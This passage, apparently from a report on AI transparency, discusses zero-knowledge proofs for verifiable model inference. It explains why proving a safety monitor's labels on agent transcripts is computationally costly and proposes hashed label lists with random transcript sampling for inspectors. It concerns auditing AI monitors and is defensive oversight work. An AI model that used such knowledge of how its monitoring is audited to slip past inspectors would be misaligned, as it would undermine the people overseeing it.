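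A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone verify that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provider that publishes a fingerprint of its model and sends a proof with each answer. Users can then check that the answer came from that model without seeing the model's inner workings.

The computation needed to prove a claim in a transparency report depends on the claim. Counting 36 cases among 10 million labels takes about 10 million additions. Proving that the monitor assigned those labels is much harder, because a model with 70 billion parameters does about 140 billion operations for a single token, 14,000 times as many as the entire count. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that researchers have produced such proofs only for selected neural networks,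 and that the time and memory required vary greatly with the model's design and the length of the text. Agent transcripts can run to millions of tokens, which makes them among the least suitable texts for such proofs. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, consider full zero-knowledge auditing best suited to occasional audits on request.

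These more advanced tools still need work. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a workshop in May 2026 where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed them. In December, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he isn't an expert, concluded in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the tools for verifying international agreements on AI weren't ready for use.

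A developer can often do without a proof by giving inspectors the list of labels, each linked to the hash of its transcript, and keeping the transcripts private. The inspectors could then recount the labels on an ordinary laptop and request a random sample of the transcripts to check whether the labels are right.
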